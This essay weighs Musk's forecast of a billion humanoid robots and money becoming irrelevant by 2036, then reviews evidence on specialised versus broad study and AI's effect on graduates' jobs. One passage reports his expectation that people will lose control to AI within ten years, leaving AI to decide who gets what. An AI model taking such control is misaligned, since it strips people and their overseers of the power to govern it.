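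Shipments are growing faster than 2.6 times a year, so the forecast isn't absurd. But tripling production is much easier for an industry that makes a few thousand robots than for one that makes a hundred million. IDC expects shipments of more than 750,000 in 2030. If shipments rise smoothly to that level from 50,000 in 2026, the world would have about 1.5 million robots by the end of 2030. To meet the forecast, that total would then have to nearly triple every year for six years. The world's vehicle makers, after more than a century of practice, produce roughly 90 million vehicles a year and would need 11 years to make a billion.

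Two things count in Musk's favour. IDC has just raised its forecast for 2030 by about half, so professional forecasters have been too cautious as well. And unlike cars, good enough robots could build more of themselves. *Inside Elon Musk's Mind* (Mercer, 2026), a business magazine's account of Musk's ideas, describes his vision of machines that make and maintain other machines. Growth could then speed up as the number of robots rose, at least until mines, chip factories and power stations could not keep up.

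### How much work a billion robots could do

Musk compared a person, who works effectively for 40 to 50 hours a week, with a robot that works all 168. The robot therefore works 3.4 to 4.2 times as many hours.

About 3.6 billion people work worldwide. At Musk's figure of 40 to 50 hours each, they work a total of 144 billion to 180 billion hours a week. A billion robots running nonstop would work 168 billion hours, about as many as all of today's workers. They would also get about as much done, assuming a robot does as much in an hour as a person and never has to charge or wait for repairs. If robots worked at half a person's speed and stood idle half the time, they would do only a quarter as much work.

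Doubling the world's labour would be an enormous change, but it wouldn't bring about an age of abundance. The world produces about $14,000 worth of goods and services per person each year. If a billion robots doubled that and everyone got an equal share, each person would have about $28,000 a year. That is close to what Greece now produces per person, and people there still need money.

The calculation leaves out AI that has no body. Software can do digital work without a factory having to build anything, and copying it takes seconds, so legal advice and films may become almost free long before castles do. Musk's forecast of abundance relies on both software and robots. His later numbers also make it more plausible, because 100 billion robots would do 100 times as much work as people do today.

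That many robots would need a lot of electricity. Musk told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that economic output would depend on the number of robots and how much each one produces. Akram (2026), in *Elon Musk at Davos 2026*, also reports his warning that electricity would limit AI, because factories would soon make more chips than anyone could power. Suppose each robot used 300 watts on average, about as much as a few laptops. A billion robots would need about 8 percent of the electricity the world now generates, which seems manageable, but a hundred billion would need about eight times the world's current supply.

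Musk said in Davos that solar panels covering an area 100 miles by 100 miles could power the United States. By that measure, 100 billion robots would need about 60 times that area, roughly the size of Alaska. He also wants to put solar-powered data centres in space, but robots that look after elderly parents will have to charge on Earth.

Most humanoid robots today do little of the work in Musk's forecast. Entertainment, education, research and data collection accounted for over 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint's figures in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). Robots used for data collection practise tasks so that their makers can train better ones. Another 19 percent of shipments were for guiding visitors and shoppers, 13 percent for manufacturing and 5 percent for warehouses.

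### How the forecast acquired a date

Musk was vaguer in March 2023, when he told Tesla's investors that humanoid robots might eventually outnumber people. "It's not even clear what an economy is at that point," he said (Prakash, 2023, *Elon Musk says that A.I. ‘humanoid robots’ will eventually outnumber people*).

Later that year he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI could bring an "age of abundance" with universal high income, according to Gulf News. In May 2024 he put the chance of this outcome at 80 percent. Pringle (2024) noted in *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become ‘kinda like a hobby’* that Musk didn't say when it would arrive. Musk thought the difficulty would be finding meaning in life once computers and robots did everything better than people.

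Musk still gave no year when he discussed the Culture novels in November 2025, in remarks that Fortune (2026) reprinted in January. At Davos that month, he said there could not be abundance for everyone while some people still had to work.

Musk named a year when money would stop mattering in an interview that The Economist published in July 2026. Its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, pointed out that people buy shares in his companies because they expect the companies to make money, and asked whether he would do that by selling robots. Musk replied, "Money won't matter in 2036", according to the transcript on Cockatoo. Fortune (2026) quoted his reasoning: "What do you want money for? You want money for goods and services." In his view, money would have no purpose once machines made more of both than people could consume.

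Two months later, on Chinese television, he was less sure about money but surer about the good outcome, which he now rated at 90 percent. He gave no reason for the rise from 80 percent. AI's enormous improvement in those two years may explain it, but both figures are guesses. He gave the other 10 percent to machines replacing people, which leaves no chance that the robots come late, probably the most important possibility for someone choosing a career.

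In the Economist interview, Musk also said he expects people to lose control to AI within ten years, according to the summary in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). That forecast is hard to reconcile with universal high income. Money would stop mattering at about the same time as people lost control, and no government could then promise anyone a high income, because AI would control who got what.

### Optimus, and what Musk stands to gain

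Tesla's own robot, Optimus, is far from ready to do the world's work. The company's 21 October update described production at its factory in Fremont, California, as an "Early Ramp" (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). Musk told investors that Tesla had installed most of a production line meant to build a million robots a year. He said reaching that rate would take at least a year (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026). Companies outside Tesla should get their first robots around the end of 2027.

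Musk said Tesla first has to fix the AI, the mechanical design and the risk that a robot wears out after a month. The hands are the worst part because the fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant use, and they can't heal as skin does. In September, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) had reported that the hands were breaking and that the AI couldn't apply what it had learned to new tasks. Unlike Tesla's cars, its robots aren't already out collecting data, so the company plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practise in what it calls an Optimus Academy.

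Tesla doesn't seem to have changed its dates since October. EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026), from 4 December, puts the start of large-scale production around the last quarter of 2027. The Fremont line, at full speed, would take a thousand years to build a billion robots, so Musk's forecast requires hundreds of such lines, and most would presumably belong to other companies.

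The forecast also depends on how long robots last. If each one lasts five years, the world would have to build 200 million a year just to keep a billion in use, which is about twice the number of vehicles it makes now.

Still, Optimus has progressed a lot since Musk announced it in 2021. Prakash recalled that a person in a robot suit stood in for it at the announcement, and that staff had to wheel the prototype on stage a year later. In 2026, Tesla is making several hundred of the robots a week.

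Musk has a lot to gain if people believe his forecast, because Tesla's share price depends partly on hopes for Optimus. The pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved in November 2025 could bring him shares worth about a trillion dollars. One of its goals is the delivery of a million robots, a thousandth of the number he predicts for 2036. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* remarked that his outlook conveniently serves his own interests. That doesn't make the forecast false, and he may have put his money into robots because he already believed in them.

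It seems odd for Musk to amass so much money if he expects it to become useless soon. His fortune passed $1.1 trillion when SpaceX shares began trading in June 2026. Peter Diamandis asked him whether money would start to lose value just as he became a multi-trillionaire, and Musk replied, "Yeah, pretty much," according to Fortune (2026).

However, shares give their owners votes as well as money. Mercer notes that Musk has repeatedly stressed the need to keep enough influence over companies that build powerful AI. Someone who expects money to lose its importance and machines to do everything would have good reason to want control of the machines, so Musk's behaviour is consistent with that view. But it also suggests that owning shares would still matter a lot in his age of abundance.

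### What would stay scarce

Musk is right that people mostly want money for what it buys. Economists usually say money has three uses: people pay with it, compare prices in it and save it for later. These uses matter because there isn't enough of everything, so taking one thing means going without another. When something is plentiful, people don't need money to get it. For example, restaurants in many countries give diners free tap water but charge for the meal, because food takes a cook's time and the table could have gone to someone else.

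Robots could make many more things as cheap as tap water, but not land in a particular place. Suppose 200 families want to live on a street of 20 houses facing the sea. If the government doubles every family's income, each can bid twice as much, so the price of the houses roughly doubles and the same 20 families live there. Robots could help a lot by building a new street farther along the coast or a fast railway to distant beaches, but one street would still have the best view.

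The Chinese commentator 席 (2026) made the same point about Musk's interview with The Economist in *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟*. His list of things that will remain scarce includes housing, land in city centres, energy, good medical care, places in good schools and people's time. Their prices could rise even as everyone receives more money. Medical care may be the weakest item on the list, since AI and robots could supply much of it. People's time is the strongest, because even a machine that plays the piano perfectly can't add to the 50 evenings a year that a famous pianist has free.

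Some scarcity comes from comparison. A positional good is something whose value depends on others not having it, such as a house on the best street or a place at a famous university. Musk's example of a castle is partly positional. If robots build a castle for everyone who asks, each owner gets the thick walls and the view, but the castle will no longer impress neighbours who have one too.

In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off within a hundred years and might work only 15 hours a week. He distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have, such as hunger, from needs that they satisfy only by rising above others. He thought the first kind would soon be met, but conceded that the second might have no limit.

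Keynes was about right on wealth, since output per person in the United States and Britain has already grown by an amount within the range he predicted, a few years early. But he was badly wrong on work. Full-time employees in rich countries still work between 35 and 40 hours a week. They could live as people did in 1930 by working only a few hours a week, but hardly anyone wants to live that way.

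In a 2008 collection of replies to Keynes, the American economist Robert Frank offered one explanation: what people consider good quality depends on what they see around them, so they keep wanting better things even when they don't want to outdo anyone. A car that seemed fast in 1930 seems dangerously slow on a modern motorway. Musk told his Chinese interviewer that human needs have a reasonable limit and that robots will reach it, but experience in the 96 years since Keynes's prediction suggests that the limit rises over time.

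Robots could differ from the machines of the past century, which made workers more productive but still needed them. People who wanted more could get it by working. If robots don't need workers, people may still want more but have no job to earn it. Keynes's mistake is good evidence that money will keep mattering, but weaker evidence that paid work will.

Some paid work would probably survive because customers want a person to do it. Chess programs have been better than the best players for decades, and people still pay to watch humans play. The same may hold for some actors, nurses, priests and teachers. It seems unlikely that three billion people could make a living from such work, although they might if everyone were rich enough to hire each other.

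If money disappeared, people would need another way to decide who gets the houses by the sea. They could hold a lottery, keep a waiting list, leave the houses to the families that already have them, or let an official choose. Each of these has been tried, and people tend to seek favors from officials who give away houses. People might well prefer to keep money for this purpose while getting their food and furniture free. 席 interprets Musk's prediction in roughly this way. He thinks money could matter less for getting the necessities of life, and warns readers not to stop saving for retirement.

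### Paying everyone a high income

Musk's plan for sharing the abundance uses money, since the Treasury would send people cheques. When he proposed it to Beddoes, she asked where the revenue would come from and said the cheques would cause inflation, according to Gizmodo. Musk answered that if the supply of goods and services grows faster than the supply of money, prices will fall, so the real danger is deflation.

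He is right about that, given his assumption. Suppose robots raise output by 50 percent in a year and the Treasury's cheques raise the amount of money by 40 percent. If people keep spending at the same pace, there is less money for each thing on sale, and prices fall by about 7 percent. But if the cheques go out before the robots raise output, prices rise by 40 percent. A government would therefore need to know whether it was still in today's economy, where Beddoes's objection is correct, or in the one Musk predicts, where his answer is.

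Universal high income is possible only if machines multiply production, and it can't replace people's wages until then. If a high income means $100,000 a year, paying it to 340 million Americans would take $34 trillion a year, slightly more than everything the United States now produces annually. Taking the money from the rich wouldn't go far. Musk's entire $1.1 trillion fortune would give each American a single payment of about $3,200.

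Some politicians have proposed smaller payments for the years before then. In February, Rogelberg (2026) reported that a British minister, Jason Stockwood, had called for a universal basic income to cushion job losses from AI. A country could afford some version of it without the billion robots in Musk's plan.

### Who would own the robots?

Musk's Chinese interviewer asked him about technology giants monopolising resources and about how ordinary people would get their share of the abundance. Musk answered both questions by saying that robots would be too plentiful to hoard.

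His answer only partly addresses monopoly and doesn't explain how ordinary people would get their share. Robots could be everywhere while the income from them went to a few companies. A company that made a billion robots would rent them out rather than hoard them, and could collect a payment from every household every month. Even someone who bought a robot outright might depend on its maker for software, as owners of phones and cars already do.

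Two Chinese companies, Agibot and Unitree, made about three-quarters of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint. That concentration may not last, since the industry is young and competitors are arriving. If dozens of companies sold similar robots, competition would push rents down towards what the robots cost to make, and customers would get most of the benefit. Musk's confidence would be more convincing if he had mentioned competition, because cheap robots depend more on it than on the number of robots.

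Producing enough of something doesn't guarantee that everyone gets it. The world already grows enough food for everyone, yet United Nations agencies estimated that about 670 million people went hungry in 2024. Most were too poor to buy food or lived where war kept it from reaching them. More robots on farms would help some of them by lowering prices, but people with no income still couldn't buy food.

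Musk heard this objection in person on Tuesday 29 September, six days after the first excerpts of his Chinese interview appeared. President Trump gave a lunch for AI executives at the White House that day, then spoke to reporters outside the West Wing with his guests. Musk spoke for 94 seconds out of about 32 minutes, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026). He said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present, himself included, could get. A reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*).

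The reporter's point was that even if medicine were better in the future Musk describes, people without jobs would still need some way to get it. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, and Stanciuc notes that 26.7 million had none last year. The country spends almost twice as much per person on health care as comparable countries, and its people die about 3.7 years younger.

Musk answered a different question, with the standard reassurance that new jobs replace old ones. "Jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed," he said. According to the fuller version that Sri (2026) posted online, he added that "being a computer used to be a job", that nobody longs to do calculations all day, and that he expects "an evolution of roles". The obvious reply would have been universal high income, which he had mentioned a moment earlier.

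That reassurance contradicts his forecast. People who once did sums by hand found other work because machines could do sums and little else. If machines can do everything, people will have no other work to move to. In January, Musk used the same example to argue that companies run entirely by AI would easily outcompete those that still employed people. His remarks outside the White House may have been about the next few years and his January argument about later decades, but he didn't say so.

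Commentators on his July interview concentrated on the transition. Il Foglio wrote that present-day capitalism cannot jump straight to automated abundance. In its account, some professions disappear along the way, the owners of models, chips and robots gain wealth and power, and democracies have to decide who pays. 席 describes a company that replaces ten workers with one person managing several AI agents. The nine saved wages could fund lower prices or higher pay for the remaining worker, but he expects most of the money to raise profits and the share price first.

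His remedy is to give everyone a share of the machines through pension funds, public funds and the stock market, so that people receive part of the profits directly instead of waiting for a government to redistribute them. Norway does something similar with oil by putting the revenue into a fund that belongs to the whole country. Musk has similarly argued that listing companies on the stock market lets more of the public own them. But, as 席 says, people need money to buy shares and may pay too much for them. The workers who lose their wages first will have the least to invest.

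Musk also does not say which government would send the cheques. China shipped 77.9 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). The Chinese and American governments could tax the companies that make robots and AI, but Bangladesh has no such companies, and sewing robots could take away the clothing exports it depends on. Musk told The Economist that he would be happy to pay "trillions in tax", but he would presumably pay most of it to the United States.

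### What this means for a student choosing now

If machines provide plenty for everyone by 2036, a student's choice of course in 2026 will have made almost no difference to their standard of living. Someone who trained as an accountant may regret not studying music, but will have decades left to learn it, with a robot as a teacher.

The opposite mistake is far worse. A student who ignores pay because they expect money to stop mattering, and then finds that robots are still rare in 2045, could face decades of low wages. Even a student who accepts Musk's 90 percent estimate has reason to guard against the other 10 percent, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. Students will need money to live on until 2036 in any case. Learning at least one skill that employers pay for is a fairly easy precaution.

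No course of study gives much protection if machines do most of the work and a few people own them. Savings, a home or a stake in the companies would help more than any qualification, and so would a government willing to tax the owners. Broad study wouldn't provide an income, but it might be of some use to people as voters, because those who know some history and economics are better prepared to argue about who should get what.

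Debt is a risk in both of the less happy futures. A student loan is a fixed number of dollars, so if robots push wages down and prices fall as Musk expects, the borrower owes the same amount but has fewer dollars to repay it. A student who takes his forecast seriously should be especially reluctant to borrow heavily for a degree, whether in accounting or music.

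## What graduates' jobs and pay show about broad and specialised study

Americans who study engineering or computing earn far more at first than those who study the arts or humanities, but part of that advantage fades with age. Computing graduates also now have unusual trouble finding a job. No study seems to have followed people who studied as widely as Musk recommends, so the evidence comes from comparing one subject with another, vocational with academic schooling, and one major with two.

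### What students are choosing

Enrolment in computing is already falling in the United States. *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published by the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center on 29 October, reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell in a year by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent among graduate students, while total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 percent. The National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) reports that four-year colleges had lost 8.1 percent of their computing undergraduates the year before, which left about 606,000. A further fall of 12.4 percent would leave about 531,000.

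Health subjects grew by 6.2 percent at four-year colleges and 4.3 percent at two-year colleges, and no other field is listed as growing in the centre's summary. Health degrees are among the most specialised that colleges offer. NOTUS's *Which College Majors Have the Best (and Worst) Career Paths?* found that more than 75 percent of young nursing graduates work as nurses. So the clearest shift is from one kind of specialised training to another, nearly the opposite of what Musk advised.

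These numbers will change. Palmer and Knott (2026) note in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* that only about 46 percent of institutions, covering nearly eight million students, had sent in data, and that final figures will follow in January.

The figures also don't include students' reasons. When Higher Ed Dive covered the previous year's decline, Matthew Holsapple, research director at the National Student Clearinghouse, said he assumed students were seeing the same news about technology layoffs as everyone else. Some of the decline comes from students who start computing and leave, since the Clearinghouse found that computing students were the least likely to stay enrolled of those in the ten largest majors.

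Fortune (2026) reported that a Goldman Sachs analyst thinks students may be adjusting to AI faster than they did to earlier changes, when adjusting usually took a few years. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found little sign that students were avoiding degrees that lead to jobs whose tasks AI can do or help with. Both could be right if students are avoiding computing but not yet other degrees of this kind, such as accounting.

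### Jobs and pay by subject

The New York Fed (2026), a regional branch of America's central bank, tracks graduates aged 22 to 27 who are no longer studying. Their unemployment rate was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). But 42.5 percent were underemployed, meaning they had jobs that don't usually require a degree. The New York Fed counts an occupation as requiring a degree if at least half the people in it say one is necessary. This definition doesn't take pay into account, so some underemployed graduates are well paid.

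Its figures for separate subjects are older. The latest describe 2024, and Techstrong.it, a technology news site, set out the main contrast:

| Subject | Unemployed | Underemployed | Median early-career pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer engineering | 7.8% | 15.8% | $90,000 |
| Computer science | 7.0% | 19.1% | $87,000 |
| Philosophy | 5.1% | 47.1% | $52,000 |
| All subjects | 4.2% | 39.4% | $58,000 |

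Philosophy graduates were less likely than computer science graduates to be unemployed, but also less likely to have a job that required a degree. Out of 100 computer science graduates who wanted work, 93 had a job, and about 75 had one that required a degree. For philosophy graduates, the figures were 95 and about 50. Computer science graduates may also be unemployed for longer because they are holding out for a good offer, as Techstrong.it suggests, while philosophy graduates take what is available.

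"Science" is too broad a category to help someone much in choosing a subject. Physics graduates had an unemployment rate of 6.6 percent, according to Skinner, writing for SSTI, an American non-profit that promotes technology-based growth. Biology graduates earned a median of $45,000, the same as art history and anthropology graduates, according to the New York Fed lists in Royle's *Want to earn nearly $100,000 within 5 years of graduating?* Chemical and aerospace engineers earned $85,000. Ngo (2026) reported in *US's computer engineering grads post second-highest unemployment rate* that anthropology had the highest unemployment of any subject, at 7.9 percent.

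Training for one occupation doesn't guarantee good pay, either. Elementary education leads straight to a job but pays only $45,000. CBS News' *These college majors have the highest earning potential and lowest unemployment rates* puts underemployment among criminal justice graduates at nearly 66 percent, slightly higher than for the performing arts. Wally Boston's *Earnings, Underemployment, and Unemployment Rates for Recent College Graduates* attributes this to many police forces not requiring a degree.

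None of this measures breadth directly. A philosophy major concentrates on one subject just as a chemistry major does, and most American colleges make both take some courses in other fields. Two of the New York Fed's categories, general engineering and liberal arts, come closer. General engineering graduates earned $75,000, between $5,000 and $15,000 less than chemical, aerospace, mechanical and computer engineers. Encoura's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* combined unemployment, underemployment and pay from the 2023 figures into a score out of 30. Liberal arts got 5, compared with 28 for chemical engineering and 22 for computer science. The graduates with the broadest degrees did worse in both comparisons, at least at the start of their careers.

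Students choose their own subjects, though, and someone who gets through chemical engineering might have earned well with any degree. The best evidence that the subject itself matters comes from a rule at the University of California, Santa Cruz, which kept students with low introductory grades out of the economics major. In *Will Studying Economics Make You Rich?* (2022), Zachary Bleemer and Aashish Mehta compared students just above and just below the cut-off, who were otherwise much alike. Studying economics raised early-career pay by about $22,000 a year, or 46 percent. Economics doesn't train people for a particular occupation, and it was the only traditional liberal-arts subject among the top 15 of 73 in Wally Boston's ranking. Students can evidently earn well without narrow training, but their choice of subject makes a big difference.

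### Is AI taking graduates' first jobs?

Irene Chang graduated in industrial engineering from Georgia Tech in May 2026. By August she had sent about 450 applications and had 19 interviews but no offers, she told NPR (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). An engineering degree was supposed to protect graduates from such trouble finding work, and economists disagree about how much of it is due to AI.

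The main evidence that AI is reducing young people's employment comes from the payroll records of ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. The records cover millions of workers up to June 2026. Economists sorted occupations by how much of the work AI can do, then compared young people in exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, with young people in less exposed ones. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. The gap was 13 percent in the first version of the analysis, in August 2025, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Experienced workers had no such gap, which fits the idea that AI replaces what beginners know from courses before it replaces what people learn on the job.

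The payroll comparison is about occupations, so it misses graduates who never got into the occupation they trained for. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a study for the US Census Bureau, includes them by grouping graduates by major. It scores each major by the average AI exposure of the jobs its graduates used to enter. If half became programmers and half became teachers, the major's score would be midway between the scores for those two jobs. Among later graduates of the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026) names retail and food service as examples. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) compares the effect to graduating into a major recession.

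In an older study, *Cashier or Consultant?*, Altonji, Kahn and Speer (2014) found that a large recession cut the average graduate's first-year earnings by about 10 percent, and that most of the loss faded within seven years. In most of the recessions they studied, graduates in high-paying subjects suffered least. This time graduates in some of the best-paid subjects are suffering most, so past recessions may be a poor guide to how quickly they will recover.

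The mathematician Mark McClure plotted the Census data by major and found, in *Graduation Disruption* (2026), that employment fell between 2022 and 2024 in every major whose exposure to AI was more than one standard deviation above average. It also fell in some majors that AI should hardly have affected, such as intercultural and international studies, so something else probably contributed too. He points out that computing graduates still earn more than most. Even if their pay fell another 13 percent from $87,000, they would still earn about $76,000.

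Other things besides AI could have hurt the same graduates. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped hiring. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks the new research strengthens the evidence that AI is to blame but doesn't rule out this correction. Millions of LinkedIn profiles show that people who graduated from 2021 onward were already entering jobs exposed to AI at lower rates before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* blames low hiring across all industries, and notes that the information sector, which has lost jobs, employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates. Techstrong.it reports an estimate by New York Fed researchers that remote work accounts for 64 percent of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment. The reason is presumably that beginners are harder to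 train remotely.

The most direct challenge comes from Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the government's monthly household survey to check whether unemployment among new graduates jumped in June, July and August 2026, when AI use at work might have been widespread enough to affect it. They found no jump compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. The unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, but this broader measure also showed no significant rise.

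These results are less contradictory than they seem. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's survey but as a loss in the Census study. If the majors most exposed to AI supply a fifth of all graduates, a five-point fall in their employment rate would lower the overall rate by only one point, which is hard to detect in a household survey. AI has probably made some first jobs scarcer, particularly in software, without yet affecting graduates as a group very much. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026), written for the Dallas Fed, reached a similarly limited conclusion, that AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it does more efficiently than people.

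Computing was the usual example of a specialised degree that led reliably to a job, and it has become less reliable. But nobody has shown that employers are hiring generalists instead. One analysis of millions of university syllabuses even found that, after ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of the skills AI is good at found jobs faster and earned more at first.

### How the advantage of specialised training changes with age

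Specialised training should look best in people's first jobs, because its purpose is to make them useful at once. Eric Hanushek, Guido Schwerdt, Ludger Woessmann and Lei Zhang (2017) tested whether it puts them at a disadvantage later, in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle*. They used a mid-1990s survey of adults in 11 countries to compare men who had vocational schooling with men who had general schooling.

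Different kinds of people choose vocational and general education, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Hanushek and his colleagues instead looked at how the gap in employment changed with age. If vocational students were less academic, for example, that should affect them equally at 25 and at 55, so it wouldn't explain a gap that changes between those ages. Men with vocational schooling were more likely to have a job when young, but the advantage shrank with age and eventually reversed. The pattern was strongest in countries with many apprenticeships, such as Germany, Denmark and Switzerland. Their explanation is that general education makes it easier to learn new skills when old ones go out of date.

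The method is weak in one respect, because the survey's 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds were different people who had left school 30 years apart. If vocational schools took stronger pupils in the 1980s than in the 1950s, the survey would show the same result even if nobody's prospects changed with age. The researchers found a similar pattern among Austrian workers who had lost their jobs when plants closed. That supports the result, but those workers had also chosen their schooling.

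Two studies of people whose type of schooling depended partly on chance are less favourable to general education. In 1973 Romania began requiring two more years of general schooling before vocational training. Ofer Malamud and Cristian Pop-Eleches (2010) compared men born just before and just after the reform's cutoff date. The extra general schooling made men less likely to do manual work but no more likely to be employed, and they earned about the same. In Finland, Mikko Silliman and Hanna Virtanen (2022) compared applicants who narrowly got into vocational schools with those who narrowly missed. Admission raised annual income by 7 percent at age 31, with no sign that the benefit was fading.

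The Finnish result supports recommending the trades, although 31 is too young to show what happens in late middle age. The applicants near the cut-off had also applied for both routes and were probably unsure which to take, so the result may not hold for someone keen to study history. Still, the two studies suggest that the difference Hanushek and his colleagues found was only partly due to the kind of schooling, and partly due to differences between the people in each kind.

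Among college graduates, the pay advantage of technical degrees also shrinks with age. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), David Deming and Kadeem Noray used American job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how fast employers' requirements changed in each occupation, and large government surveys to see what graduates earned at each age. In their account, programmers learn new skills every year, but some of their old skills become obsolete, so experience adds less to their pay than to managers' pay.

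Graduates in applied subjects such as engineering and computer science had their largest pay advantage when they started work. In the 2018 version of the study, that advantage fell by more than half within ten years. Graduates in pure sciences such as physics and biology had no such decline. Graduates also tended to leave the fastest-changing occupations as they got older. Here too, students had chosen their own subjects, and those who choose engineering may simply care less about the promotions that raise pay at 40.

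Whether other graduates catch up completely, however, depends on who is in the comparison. According to Ngo, computer engineering graduates aged 35 to 45 earn a median of $131,000 and computer science graduates $120,000. In the 2023 figures listed by Allwork.Space, economics graduates were close behind computer scientists in mid-career, at $110,000 to $115,000, but history graduates earned only $77,000 and English graduates $70,000. The New York Fed's pay figures exclude everyone with a higher degree, such as history graduates who became lawyers.

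Deming included such people in a 2019 article for the New York Times. By age 40, men who had studied social science or history earned about $131,000 on average, more than the $124,000 or so for men who had studied computing or engineering. Highly paid managers and lawyers raised the average for social science and history. Many of the history graduates who caught up had therefore specialised later, at law school or business school. That is a reasonable way to follow Musk's advice, but it takes extra years and often means extra debt.

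### Two majors instead of one

John Collison argued that knowing two fields makes people more productive. Andrew Hanks and colleagues (2024) looked for a different benefit in *Do Double Majors Face Less Risk?* They treated a second major as a way to spread risk, like an investor's second share. The researchers measured how much the earnings of single and double majors moved when something disturbed the pay of people with a particular major.

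Double majors were 56 percent protected against earnings shocks, so a shock that cut a single major's earnings by 10 percent would cut a double major's by about 4.4 percent. The protection was stronger when the two subjects were less related, so history with computing should be safer than mathematics with computing. Double majors also tended to work in jobs that needed more varied skills, and less often in jobs closely tied to either subject.

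This is the most encouraging result for Musk's advice, because the benefit is greater when the two subjects are less alike. But students who complete two majors are probably more organised and ambitious than average, and such people may cope better with a bad job market whatever they studied. The study also looks at students who learned two subjects thoroughly, so it doesn't show that learning a little of ten would give the same protection. And a second major gives little protection if AI reduces the demand for graduates in both fields at once, which could happen even with subjects as different as computing and graphic design, because AI is good at both.

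### Evidence from China

Chinese viewers would find Musk's advice harder to follow than American viewers would. Chinese applicants usually choose a major when they apply to university, their exam scores limit the choice, and changing later can be hard. In recent years, surveys of new graduates by the Chinese consultancy MyCOS have put engineering and computing degrees near the top for starting pay, much as in the United States. In both countries, the higher pay may partly reflect who chooses these degrees.

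The most useful Chinese study concerns younger students. Prashant Loyalka and colleagues (2016) followed more than 10,000 pupils in two provinces, some at academic high schools and some studying computing at vocational ones. They compared similar pupils and used statistical methods meant to remove bias from which pupils chose which kind of school. The vocational pupils ended up much worse at mathematics than the academic pupils, and worse than when they had started, but were no better at computing.

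Those pupils gave up general knowledge without gaining any specialised skill. The study measured test scores rather than pay, and its results probably reflect weak schools more than specialisation, since specialised training such as Germany's apprenticeships does teach skills. For a Chinese family, the quality of a particular course may matter more than whether it is broad.

### If skills change faster

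All these studies of working lives use data from before AI could do much professional work. Hanushek and his colleagues' survey is 30 years old, and Deming and Noray's data on job advertisements end in 2019. The men in their fifties who did well with a general education had to adapt to computers, which still needed people to operate them.

By Deming and Noray's reasoning, faster change in job skills should strengthen the case for general education. If AI makes a programmer's skills go out of date in three years instead of ten, the pay advantage of a computing degree will shrink sooner, and the ability to learn something else will be worth more. The decline in software jobs for beginners fits this, because it removes some of the early pay advantage that made up for the smaller advantage later.

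But adaptability helps only while there are other jobs to move to, and even adaptable people need a first job. Experienced workers in AI-exposed occupations have so far kept their jobs, but a generalist can't gain that experience without first being hired.

The financial case for a general education depends on a long career, so Musk's forecast that money will stop mattering in 2036 works against his advice, at least for anyone who needs the money. Specialised training pays most in the first years of a career, while general education pays off in middle age, if at all. An 18-year-old who starts college in 2026 will graduate in 2030 and turn 40 in 2048. If Musk is right, only the first six years of that graduate's earnings will matter. At 2024 pay, a computer scientist in steady work would earn about $210,000 more than a philosopher in those six years, and the philosopher would never get the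 chance to catch up.
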